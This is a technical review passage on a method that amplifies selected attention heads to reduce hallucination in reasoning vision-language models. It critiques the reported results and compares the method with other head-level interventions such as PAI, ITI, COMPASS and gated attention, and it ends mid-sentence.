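The method is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Lu and colleagues attribute these models' hallucinations to two failures. In perceptual bias, which they place in shallow layers, the model misreads the image. In reasoning drift, which they place in deeper layers, the model reads the image correctly but loses track of the evidence as it reasons.

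One example pairs an electoral map on which Texas is blue with the question of whether the Republicans won the state. The unmodified model described Texas as red and answered yes, while the rescaled model described it as blue and answered no. Another example pairs an image of a speech addressed to Brezhnev with the question of whether the text is talking to Gorbachev. The unmodified model identified Brezhnev's name but answered that the speech was meant for Gorbachev. The rescaled model answered correctly but still hallucinated in its written reasoning, which claimed that the image refers to Gorbachev.

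To connect such examples with particular heads, Lu and colleagues drew contribution maps based on Michel and colleagues' gradient score. For the Brezhnev question, they credit stronger reasoning heads in layers 10–23. But they describe splitting a layer's output into heads after the output matrix has mixed the heads together, which is the error Huang found in existing ablation code. If their code does this, the maps do not show what individual heads contribute. The rescaling itself does not have this problem.

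### From attention weights to gains

The method needs two layer boundaries, two thresholds and two gains. In each layer ℓ, it works as follows:

1. Compute the attention weights and head outputs as usual.
2. For each head, average the visual attention share over the N positions the model is processing:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in V} a_{ij}$$

3. Label the head a perception head if $\ell \le \ell_{\text{perc}}$ and $S \ge \tau_{\text{perc}}$.
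4. Label it a reasoning head if $\ell \ge \ell_{\text{reas}}$ and $S \le \tau_{\text{reas}}$.
5. Multiply the outputs of perception heads by $g_{\text{perc}}$ and those of reasoning heads by $g_{\text{reas}}$. Leave all other heads at a gain of 1.
6. Join the outputs, multiply them by the output matrix and continue as usual.

With $O_h$ as a head's result before the output matrix, the layer's attention output becomes

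$$Y = \mathrm{Concat}(g_1 O_1, \dots, g_H O_H)\, W_O$$

Lu and colleagues selected these settings:

| Setting | Kimi-VL | Ocean-R1 | R1-Onevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last perception layer, $\ell_{\text{perc}}$ | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Minimum visual share, $\tau_{\text{perc}}$ | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Perception gain, $g_{\text{perc}}$ | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| First reasoning layer, $\ell_{\text{reas}}$ | 5 | 3 | 3 |
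| Maximum visual share, $\tau_{\text{reas}}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning gain, $g_{\text{reas}}$ | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Suppose that layer 5 of Ocean-R1 had only four heads, each of which adds two numbers to the residual stream:

| Head | Visual share | Group | Gain | Original output | Rescaled output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Perception | 1.16 | (2, 1) | (2.32, 1.16) |
| B | 0.12 | Neither | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
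| C | 0.03 | Neither | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D | 0.006 | Reasoning | 1.30 | (−1, 2) | (−1.30, 2.60) |
| Sum | | | | (2, 3) | (2.02, 3.76) |

The table shows outputs after the output matrix, but scaling a head before the matrix has the same effect as scaling it after. The two boosts almost cancel in the first number and add up in the second, so the result depends on how the selected heads' outputs combine.

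The same heads would get different gains at other depths. Head D would keep a gain of 1 in layer 2 because the reasoning range starts later, and so would head A in layer 12 because the perception range ends earlier.

Lu and colleagues note that the number of selected heads varies from token to token, so an implementation has to reapply the selection rule during generation. When the model generates one token at a time, the newest token is the only position to average over.

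This makes the perception label depend on the length of the text. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 600 image tokens and 100 question tokens has a visual share of 600/700 = 0.86, well above Ocean-R1's threshold of 0.22. After the model writes 2,200 tokens of reasoning, the head's share falls to 600/2,900 = 0.21. It no longer counts as a perception head, so the method stops amplifying it, even though it still spreads its attention evenly.

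### The reported gains

Lu and colleagues tested three models from only two model families. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision each have about 7 billion, and their developers fine-tuned both from Qwen2.5-VL.

Two of the benchmarks test mathematics: MathVista has problems about charts, diagrams and everyday scenes, and MathVision has problems from mathematics competitions. The researchers used the smaller "mini" version of each. HallusionBench has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including optical illusions and altered charts. MMStar and SEED-Bench test a broader mix of visual abilities. MMStar has 1,500 questions, selected so that a model can't answer them without the image.

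The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after rescaling:

| Benchmark | Kimi-VL | Ocean-R1 | R1-Onevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.5 → 69.8 | 54.6 → 59.3 | 59.9 → 60.1 |
| MathVision | 56.2 → 60.5 | 20.1 → 26.0 | 33.5 → 39.1 |
| HallusionBench | 64.8 → 68.2 | 49.4 → 53.6 | 58.3 → 60.8 |
| MMStar | 59.8 → 66.5 | 45.2 → 50.8 | 56.3 → 58.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.3 → 69.7 | 59.8 → 66.5 | 68.5 → 69.5 |
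| Average gain, in points | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

All 15 scores rose. Half of R1-Onevision's total gain comes from MathVision alone, and its score on MathVista hardly changed.

Lu and colleagues compared rescaling with three other methods that need no training. VCD, which contrasts the model's predictions for the original image and a distorted copy, raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. AGLA, which adds a second view of the image that highlights the relevant regions, raised it by 1.2 points. AGLA beat rescaling in only one of the 15 comparisons, by 0.1 points.

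The third method, CGD, lowered accuracy in every comparison, by 11 points on average. It uses a separate model to favour sentences that match the image, and its developers had shown that it reduces hallucination in captions. It may have done badly here because many sentences in a mathematical argument do not describe the image. The fact that rescaling outperformed CGD is therefore only weak evidence for rescaling.

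#### Running time

Rescaling adds little computation. According to the formula in the paper's complexity analysis, calculating the visual share adds one operation to the 257 already needed for each attention weight in a 128-dimensional head, an increase of about 0.4%. Measured time per batch rose by 0–5% depending on the benchmark, for example from 101 to 103 seconds on HallusionBench. By comparison, AGLA added 5–67%, VCD 36–146% and CGD 258–624%. The figure in the paper's abstract, "only 9% baseline latency", does not match any of the measured increases.

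The slowdown may be greater in practice than these times indicate. The method needs the full table of attention weights, and Lu and colleagues tested it with a standard attention function that computes this table. Many deployed systems use faster routines that never store the table, so they would have to give up some speed to use the method.

#### Low starting scores

Ocean-R1's starting score on MathVista is surprisingly low. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, it scored 54.6% unmodified and 59.3% after rescaling. Both scores are below the 66.8% that the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Ocean-R1 was built from. Yet Ocean-R1's developers reported that their training had raised that model's score by more than 4 points. R1-Onevision, at 59.9%, also scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

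Different prompts, length limits or ways of extracting the answer could explain the gap. A model can lose points when its answer is cut off or unreadable, so amplifying heads might recover some of those points by making responses shorter or clearer. Lu and colleagues don't report how long the responses were or how many lacked a readable answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better perception or reasoning.

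### Where does perception end and reasoning begin?

In the selected settings, the layer ranges for perception and reasoning heads overlap. With layers numbered from 0, the perception range in Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision covers layers 0–7, and the reasoning range covers layers 3–27, which is 25 of the 28 layers. In Kimi-VL, the ranges overlap in layers 5–10. Where the ranges overlap, only a head's visual share determines its group. A perception head's share must be above 0.22 and a reasoning head's below 0.01, so no head can belong to both groups.

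The perception range also ends before the layers where related models do much of their visual processing. *Same Attention, Different Truths* finds that in Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier relative of the model behind Ocean-R1, attention to the image is low in early layers and highest in roughly layers 15–28. Che and colleagues found counting heads in layers 18–24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. These heads are also outside the range, so they could not receive the perception gain, however much they attended to the image.

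*Same Attention, Different Truths* also compares words for objects in the picture with words for hallucinated ones. In all four models it examines, attention to the image was similar for both kinds of word, although Jiang and colleagues had found less attention for hallucinated objects in the middle layers of LLaVA. If the similarity holds in general, a high visual share doesn't distinguish a head that reads the image correctly from one that misreads it, and the selection rule would amplify both.

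#### What happens when the boundaries move

Lu and colleagues varied the two boundaries in Ocean-R1, keeping the thresholds and gains fixed, and tested the combinations on three benchmarks, one from each of their categories. When the reasoning range started deep in the network, accuracy varied by about 5% depending on the perception boundary and the task. The method improves accuracy by about as much on average, so the choice of boundaries matters, although Lu and colleagues describe the effects of the settings as stable over a broad range.

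The best boundaries also depended on the task. On SEED-Bench, the best results came from ending the perception range at layers 5–9 and starting the reasoning range at layers 2–5. On MathVision, accuracy peaked when the reasoning range started at about layer 10. The good settings for the two benchmarks did not overlap, so a user who doesn't know what kind of question to expect has to compromise.

Starting the reasoning range at about layer 24 also worked well, but starting it at layers 10–17 often worked badly. Lu and colleagues conclude that perception and reasoning are intertwined in these middle layers. The experiment cannot show this directly, because the ranges contain one another:

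| First reasoning layer | Layers in the reasoning range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3–27 |
| 10 | 10–27 |
| 17 | 17–27 |
| 24 | 24–27 |

All four ranges include layers 24–27. If starting at layer 24 works well but starting at layer 17 works badly, adding layers 17–23 did harm. If starting at layer 3 works well again, adding the early layers must have offset that harm. So part of the benefit of the selected settings may come from "reasoning" heads in layers 3–9, which would be associated with perception under the perceive-then-reason account. Amplifying one narrow band of layers at a time would have shown more clearly which layers help.

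Lu and colleagues accept in their limitations section that no sharp threshold separates perception from reasoning. They suggest that good settings form bands, that some layers have mixed roles, and that future work should replace the single boundary with a more detailed map. This view is more modest than the staged division on which they base their method.

#### Thresholds and gains

The thresholds determine how many heads the method amplifies. Lu and colleagues report that reasoning thresholds worked best when they selected about 50–150 heads on average, which they describe as about 6.4% of all heads. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so 50 heads is 6.4% and 150 is 19%. Lu and colleagues also report that performance declined as the selection grew from about 6% to 18%, which is almost the same range as the one they recommend, so it is unclear whether 150 heads is a good choice or already too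 many.

Raising the reasoning gain to 1.10 already improved performance by about 10%, while changing the perception gain had less consistent effects across benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report an improvement of about 15% on MathVista at the selected gains, but their main results for the same model and settings show an improvement of 4.7 points, or 9% of the starting score. They may have measured the 15% from a different starting point, but they do not name one.

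### Boosting one group at a time

If the two groups have the functions that their labels suggest, perception heads should help more with visual questions and reasoning heads more with mathematics. Lu and colleagues tested this by amplifying each group alone. These are the changes in accuracy from the unmodified model, in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Perception heads only | Reasoning heads only | Both |
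|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | MathVista | +5.7 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| | MathVision | +2.3 | +6.6 | +4.3 |
| | HallusionBench | +1.0 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| | MMStar | +6.7 | +3.5 | +6.7 |
| | SEED-Bench | +2.2 | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Ocean-R1 | MathVista | +0.5 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| | MathVision | +6.0 | +4.3 | +5.6 |
| | HallusionBench | −1.3 | +5.0 | +4.2 |
| | MMStar | −1.5 | +5.2 | +5.5 |
| | SEED-Bench | +0.8 | +2.2 | +6.8 |
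| R1-Onevision | MathVista | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| | MathVision | +0.4 | −3.9 | +5.6 |
| | HallusionBench | +2.4 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| | MMStar | +1.5 | −2.5 | +1.8 |
| | SEED-Bench | +2.8 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

MathVista and MathVision are mathematical benchmarks, and Lu and colleagues class HallusionBench as visual reasoning. Across the three models, amplifying the expected group of heads (reasoning heads for mathematics, perception heads for visual reasoning) helped more in six of nine comparisons, though in one of the six the difference was only 0.1 points. The exceptions were large. In Ocean-R1, amplifying reasoning heads raised the HallusionBench score by 5 points, while amplifying perception heads lowered it. In R1-Onevision, amplifying reasoning heads alone lowered the score by 3.9 points on MathVision, the benchmark that should have benefited most.

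Amplifying both groups gave the best result in 11 of the 15 cases, and the average gain was about twice that of amplifying either group alone. This is the best evidence that the combination matters. In the other four cases, amplifying one group alone did better, most clearly the reasoning heads in Kimi-VL on MathVision (+6.6, against +4.3 for both groups) and the perception heads in R1-Onevision on SEED-Bench (+2.8, against +1.0 for both).

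The effects of amplifying each group of heads alone often do not add up to the effect of amplifying both. In R1-Onevision on MathVision, the separate effects sum to −3.5 points, but amplifying both groups gave +5.6. In Kimi-VL on MathVista, they sum to +11.6, but amplifying both gave only +6.3. Lu and colleagues interpret such results as an interaction between perception and reasoning. The Kimi-VL result also fits a simpler explanation, in which amplifying almost any sizeable set of heads produces the same change, such as a clearer final answer, so amplifying a second set adds little.

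The two results tables also give different scores for Ocean-R1 on MathVision. With both groups of heads amplified, the score is 26.01% in the main results but 25.68% in the ablation, where amplifying perception heads alone gives 26.01%. The difference is small, but it determines whether perception heads alone beat the full method here or only tie with it.

### Is amplifying heads safer than turning them down?

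Lu and colleagues only ever raise gains, which they justify with what they call the minimal editing principle. They argue that researchers should strengthen heads known to be useful and leave heads with unknown functions alone. To make this precise, they choose a direction v in the residual stream that represents doing the task well, and measure how far each head's output points that way:

$$u_h = o_h \cdot v$$

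If one ignores normalisation, changing the gains moves the stream along this direction by

$$\Delta \approx \sum_h (g_h - 1)\, u_h$$

Raising the gains of a useful set of heads makes Δ positive. They assume the heads outside the selected groups are harmless on average, so their total u is zero or more. Turning those heads down therefore makes Δ zero or negative. They conclude that selective amplification yields a "guaranteed positive gain", while any scheme that turns heads down is less reliable.

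The formula is a sound approximation, but the guarantee holds only if the selected heads help. With a gain of 1.3, Δ is 0.3 × 2 = +0.6 if their total u is 2, but −0.3 if it is −1. The selection rule uses depth and attention, not u, so it can't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Some ablation results contradict the premise that the selected heads help. For example, amplifying only the reasoning heads in R1-Onevision lowered accuracy on three benchmarks.

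If the average head is harmless or slightly helpful, as the argument assumes of the remaining heads, then amplifying a random set of heads should be too. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the selected heads to do better than random ones.

The argument against attenuation applies only to turning heads down without knowing what they do. If two heads are known to be harmful, with u of −0.5 and −0.3, lowering both gains from 1 to 0.7 gives Δ = −0.3 × (−0.5 − 0.3) = +0.24, an improvement. Such heads seem to exist. Nam and colleagues found heads that interfered with a task, and removing those heads raised accuracy.

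*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports harmful heads in a setting closer to this one, questions with a false premise that the image contradicts. In five open vision-language models, some heads made the model more likely to accept the premise and others made it less likely, and the harmful effects were spread across more heads than the protective ones. On such questions, the remaining heads may not be harmless on average. A head that makes the model favour the question over the image might also attend almost entirely to text, and the rule would then label it a reasoning head and amplify it.

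The sum also leaves out normalisation and the effects on later layers. Lu and colleagues compare amplification and attenuation only in theory and report no experiment that attenuates heads. Their caution is still reasonable in practice, since a gain of 1 preserves whatever an unfamiliar head does.

They also acknowledge that using two thresholds is a simple way to choose heads. They propose scoring each head by several signals, including its depth, visual share and consistency, and choosing a different set of heads for each input. They expect this could increase the gain, but also the computation required and the variability of the results.

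### Error bars, tuning and random heads

Each score in the paper has an error bar, ranging from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. Lu and colleagues do not state what the bars measure or how many runs they cover. They are probably too small to include the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of questions. For an accuracy of 45% on the 1,500 questions of MMStar, that uncertainty alone gives a standard error of

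$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1500}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points, while the error bar for Ocean-R1 is 0.4. The bars more likely show how much the score varied when the same model answered the same questions again. Ocean-R1's gain of 5.5 points on MMStar is large by either measure. R1-Onevision's gains on MathVista (0.2 points) and SEED-Bench (1.0) are smaller than their own error bars.

The choice of settings is a more serious concern. Lu and colleagues chose the boundaries of 3 and 7 based on the boundary experiment, which used three of the five benchmarks in the main results. They tested the thresholds and gains under the same conditions as the main results and report no separate tuning data. Picking the best of many settings inflates the apparent improvement. If 50 settings were equally good and their measured scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest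 score would be about 2.2 points too high.

The results across models are what one would expect from such tuning. Ocean-R1, the model used to choose the boundaries, improved the most (5.4 points). R1-Onevision, which has the same underlying model and uses the same boundaries, improved the least (2.2 points). The two models were also trained differently, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from tuning. The 2.2 points may be the better guide to what a new user could expect without a new search, although R1-Onevision has its own perception threshold and gain.

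Lu and colleagues also do not report applying the same gains to the same number of random heads in the same layers, so the improvement could come from a general effect of making attention outputs larger. They do compare the full method with the unmodified model, three other methods and rescaling each group of heads alone.

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* includes a control of this kind in a test that stops 5 or 10 heads in every layer, depending on the model, from attending to the image during reasoning. Blocking the heads it identifies as visual lowered accuracy significantly more than blocking random heads or those with the lowest visual share. Depth cannot explain the difference, because each set contained the same number of heads per layer. The test shows that accuracy depends on those heads, but not that amplifying them would improve it.

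## How does rescaling compare with other ways of intervening on heads?

A gain scales a head's output without changing what the head reads or the direction of that output. Other methods can make a head read a part of the input it was neglecting, or add information the head did not write. Some have changed models' behaviour a great deal, but most need example data, and when applied too strongly they make a model ignore part of its input or stop giving usable answers.

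### One head under different changes

Suppose a caption calls a car red, but the picture shows a blue one. A head reads from one text token, which supplies (4, 0), and one image token, which supplies (0, 4). The first number adds to the score for "red" and the second to the score for "blue". The attention scores are 1.1 for the text and 0 for the image, which give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The head therefore writes (3, 1). The last column shows the same head with a blank picture, whose token supplies (0, 0).

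| Change | Output, blue car | Output, blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Gain of 2 | (6, 2) | (6, 0) |
| Add 2.2 to the image token's attention score | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Add the fixed vector (0, 3) to the output | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Multiply only the "blue" component by 4 | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Gate that depends on the input (0.2, then 0.9) | (0.6, 0.2) | (2.7, 0) |

Rescaling the head keeps the ratio at 3 to 1, so it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. Changing the attention score makes the head attend to the picture. Adding a vector also makes the model answer "blue", but it adds just as much "blue" when the picture is blank. Scaling only the "blue" component avoids that problem, but requires knowing which direction represents "blue". The gate turns the head down when the caption and the picture conflict, so other heads determine the answer.

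### Changing where a head reads

To make a vision-language model rely more on the image, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, raise the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax. Their method, PAI, applies this rule at the position where the model is about to generate a word:

$$s_{j} \leftarrow s_{j} + \alpha\,|s_{j}| \qquad \text{for every image token } j$$

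With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies the token's weight by e ≈ 2.7 before normalisation. A score of −4 becomes −2, which multiplies the weight by 7.4. Because the rule uses the score's absolute value, it also gives a large boost to tokens a head strongly avoids, although Liu and colleagues write that heads with low attention to the image receive less intervention.

PAI also subtracts part of the prediction that the model makes without the image. With both steps, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 46.6% to 24.8%. The strength has to be just right, as a separate test on LLaVA shows (a higher F1 means that captions name the objects more completely and correctly):

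| α | Captions with a hallucinated object | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.2% | 75.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 |
| 0.7 | Stopped because the responses broke down | – |

At a strength of 0.6, the captions contain few false objects but also leave out many real ones. MiniGPT-4, which has far fewer image tokens, needed only 0.2 and broke down at 0.6.

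Raising every image token's score also strengthens tokens that carry little information. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) gave a model a plain black image and found that fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total relevance. *PAINT* (2025) therefore boosts only selected image tokens, and reports hallucination rates up to 62.3% lower than PAI's.

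#### Making a model follow marked text

The same idea can make a text model pay more attention to an instruction. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, show that three such methods all amount to adding a constant to some of the scores. PASTA lowers the scores of everything outside the marked text, in selected heads. SpotLight raises the instruction's scores in all heads whenever its share of attention falls below a target. Their own method, InstaBoost, adds the same constant B to the instruction's scores in every head and layer. If the instruction had a share p of a head's attention, its new share is

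$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{B}}{p\,e^{B} + 1 - p}$$

With B = 2, a 10% share of attention becomes 45%, and the rest of the prompt gets 55% instead of 90%. A large B can therefore make the model neglect details it needs for its answer. Guardieiro and colleagues compared these methods on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. InstaBoost matched or beat plain instructions, the two other attention methods and five methods that add vectors to the model's activations. SpotLight's answers became less relevant, which the researchers attribute to too much focus on the instruction.

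InstaBoost needs no search for the right heads, unlike PASTA. Like the method of Lu and colleagues, PASTA also needs the full table of attention weights. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, get round this by editing the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes attention:

$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

Here P picks out the part of the key that changes when the same passage is paired with a relevant question instead of an irrelevant one. The edit therefore scales one component of the key, just as the toy example scaled one component of a vector. The edit added about 0.03 seconds per sample, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA. In the Qwen3 models, the heads whose keys responded most to relevance were in the middle and late layers. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) extends the approach to the value vectors, which changes the information a head gets from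 the marked tokens as well as the attention weight they receive.

Choosing heads carefully may matter less than it seems for this kind of steering. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) selects heads by activation patching, then raises the scores of one modality (image or text) and lowers those of the other, most strongly in the heads with the largest patching effect. But when Kadir and Sonntag redirected attention on a set of pointing tasks, random heads from the same layers had 73% of the effect of the chosen heads.

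### Changing what a head writes

The best-known method for changing the direction of a head's output is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted to make models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones and kept the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they subtracted the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. During generation, they added this direction to the head's output:

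$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Ma and colleagues later used a rule of the same form, where σ is the head's normal variation, α is the strength, and θ is the direction scaled to length 1.

The main settings were 48 heads and a strength of 15. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, improved from 32.5% to 65.1% on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Informativeness matters because a model can be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment", and a high strength pushed the model towards that answer.

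Both the choice of direction and the choice of heads helped. When Li, Patel and colleagues shifted selected heads in LLaMA-7B along the true-minus-false direction, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. It rose only to 31.2% with a random direction, and to 35.4% when they shifted all the heads. When each method could use 5% of the questions, putting examples in the prompt did better than ITI (49.5% against 43.5%), and using both gave 51.4%.

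ITI adds almost no computation when the model runs, because the added vector is the same for every input and a developer can store it in the model's weights.

#### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) keeps ITI's update rule but applies it to mathematics and chooses the heads differently. Its direction separates problems that a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. A probe can detect this difference in many heads, but shifting most of them does not help. *COMPASS* therefore identifies the words that begin correct answers more often than wrong ones, and chooses the eight heads whose shift would most raise those words' scores.

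They compared COMPASS with ITI and with Fractional Reasoning, which shifts every layer along the difference between a direct prompt and a step-by-step one. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
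| Unchanged | 66.8 | 42.4 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 49.4 | 68.4 |
| ITI | 73.8 | 23.6 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Fractional Reasoning | 79.9 | 42.2 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 72.7 |
| COMPASS | 83.7 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |

ITI scored 20 points below the unchanged model, partly because of a poor choice of strength. With a strength close to zero, it could have matched that model.

COMPASS's gains are large, but the prompts told the models to answer directly, and on MATH-500 two of the three prompts asked for only the final answer. In Llama, the first word the method promotes is "To", as in "To find the total…", so the model begins to work the problem out. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 83.4%, 92.3% and 96.1% on GSM8K for the three models, which is about as good as COMPASS or better, so COMPASS seems to switch on a way of answering that the models already had. It used 20–70% fewer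 tokens than this prompting did.

Dutta and colleagues ran the control missing from the study by Lu and colleagues. On MATH-500, shifting the chosen heads in Llama raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while shifting random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%. Shifting the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, one head provided more than half of the gain.

#### Shifting heads towards the image

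In *CAST*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to vision-language models. They noticed that heads attend more to the image when a user asks for a description than when the user asks a specific question. They used 1,000 examples to compute how each head's output differs between the two kinds of request, then added this difference to about 100 heads while the model answered ordinary questions. On POPE, LLaVA's accuracy on randomly chosen objects rose from 83.3% to 89.9%.

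Computing a separate difference for each image gave only 88.2% and made the model 1.8 times slower, so the average over many images works at least as well. This suggests that the added vector makes the model rely more on visual information in general and does not supply facts about the picture. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a middle course by storing several truthfulness vectors and picking the one whose examples are most similar to the current input.

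A fixed vector can also encode the wrong thing. If the correct answer was usually option B in the examples, the direction may represent "B" rather than "correct". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this in an ITI-style experiment by computing the direction and then changing which label stands for which answer.

These studies intervened successfully on heads at very different depths. ITI's most accurate probes were in early to middle layers, and CAST's heads were mostly in layers 7–20 of 32. COMPASS used the last layer of Llama and the last two of Qwen3. COMPASS's score measures only a head's direct effect on the output words and ignores what later layers do, so it favours heads near the end of the network. Where researchers find "reasoning heads" therefore depends partly on how they look for them.

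Some newer methods do not use a fixed vector. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Steering Vector* that simple prompting often beats activation steering on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering methods. They train a network to move activations in several steps, by different amounts for different tokens. Their method is the first learned one to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, but it does not intervene on individual heads.

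### Finding heads by the words they write

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, choose heads by breaking their outputs down into components that correspond to words. The model's output matrix has one vector for each word it can produce. To find "colour heads", the researchers keep only the vectors for colour words and run an algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit on each head:

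1. Collect the head's outputs on many inputs.
2. Find the word vector that best matches these outputs overall, by adding up the absolute dot products across all inputs.
3. Fit the outputs as closely as possible with the words chosen so far, and subtract the fit.
4. Repeat with what is left, typically 50 times.
5. Score the head by the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen words explain.

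Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on one input and (2, 0) on another, and the vector for "red" is (1, 0). The dot products with "red" add up to 5, and subtracting the part of each output that lies along "red" leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0). The squares of the original numbers sum to 14 and the squares of the remainder sum to 1, so "red" alone explains 13/14, or about 93%, of the output. One step of this method on a single input is the same as the logit lens.

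Head Pursuit uses components only to choose the heads. Basile and colleagues then multiply each chosen head's whole output by −1 to suppress a concept or by 5 to enhance it. This is a form of rescaling, with much more extreme gains than the 1.16–1.40 that Lu and colleagues use.

In Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country, and reduced it less on other questions. Reversing 32 heads linked to toxic words cut the number of toxic responses to 49% of the original on one benchmark and 66% on another. With random heads from the same layers, the figures were 95% and 113%.

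The researchers then tested both reversing and enhancing heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B as it captioned photos. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all words for colours, sentiments or quantities, while the captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 increased the number of such words by more than 60%. Enhancing the colour heads changed "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "a black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater".

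These experiments are good evidence that gains can control a model's choice of words, because the random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the enhancement test counted colour words whether or not the colours were right, and the caption-quality measure compares wording with human captions. The "1% of heads" in the paper's abstract describes the smallest successful interventions, while the enhancement by 60% used about 3% of the heads.

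### Learning the gains

One can train gains instead of setting them by hand. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) does this for individual neurons in vision-language models. It freezes the model's weights, gives each selected neuron a scaling factor, and adjusts the factors on a small development set to improve performance on one task. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The same procedure would work with one factor per head, requiring at most 784 trained numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Causal Head Gating is similar, but its factors cannot exceed 1.

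A learned factor is still the same for every input. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, build gates into the model before training and let each gate depend on the token that the model is processing:

$$o_h' = o_h \odot \sigma(x W_h)$$

Here x is the layer's input at that position, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The gate can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each entry of its output (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). The researchers trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better:

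| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| One per head, depends on input | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| One per output entry, depends on input | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One per output entry, same for all inputs | 5.917 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| One per output entry, limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 52.8 |

The fixed gates improved perplexity only about 40% as much as the input-dependent gates did, and they did not improve performance on GSM8K. This agrees with the theoretical model of softmax heads discussed earlier, in which one fixed weight per head could not work for inputs with opposite signals. It also suggests that gains that stay the same across inputs will have limited benefits. Lu and colleagues' gains vary slightly with the input, since a head gets its boost only when its visual attention share meets the threshold.

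The trained gates mostly turn heads down. Their average value was 0.17 with one gate per head, and preventing them from closing removed about half of the benefit. With the gates, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 47% to 5%, probably because a head with nothing useful to add no longer needs an attention sink. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, only turn heads up. The two results are compatible because a model trained with gates can adapt its other weights to them, whereas a finished model's weights were trained with its heads at full strength.

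Gates for whole heads added only 1.6 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model and slowed it by less than 2%. But the gates have to be present during training, so they don't help someone who wants to change an existing model.

Tan and colleagues identify the heads that a trained model needs for retrieval, most of which are in deeper layers, and keep full attention only for those. The other heads switch to linear attention, which takes less compute. The two kinds of head produce outputs of different sizes, so the model also rescales each head's output before combining them. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model handled long texts as well as a model with three linear layers for every full one.

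### Leaving the heads alone

Contrastive decoding changes only the final word scores. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), as *QCVS* (2026) summarises it, one compares the model's predictions for the original image and for a distorted copy. Words that remain likely when the image is unreadable probably come from the model's expectations about language, so the method lowers their scores. With γ as the strength, a common form is

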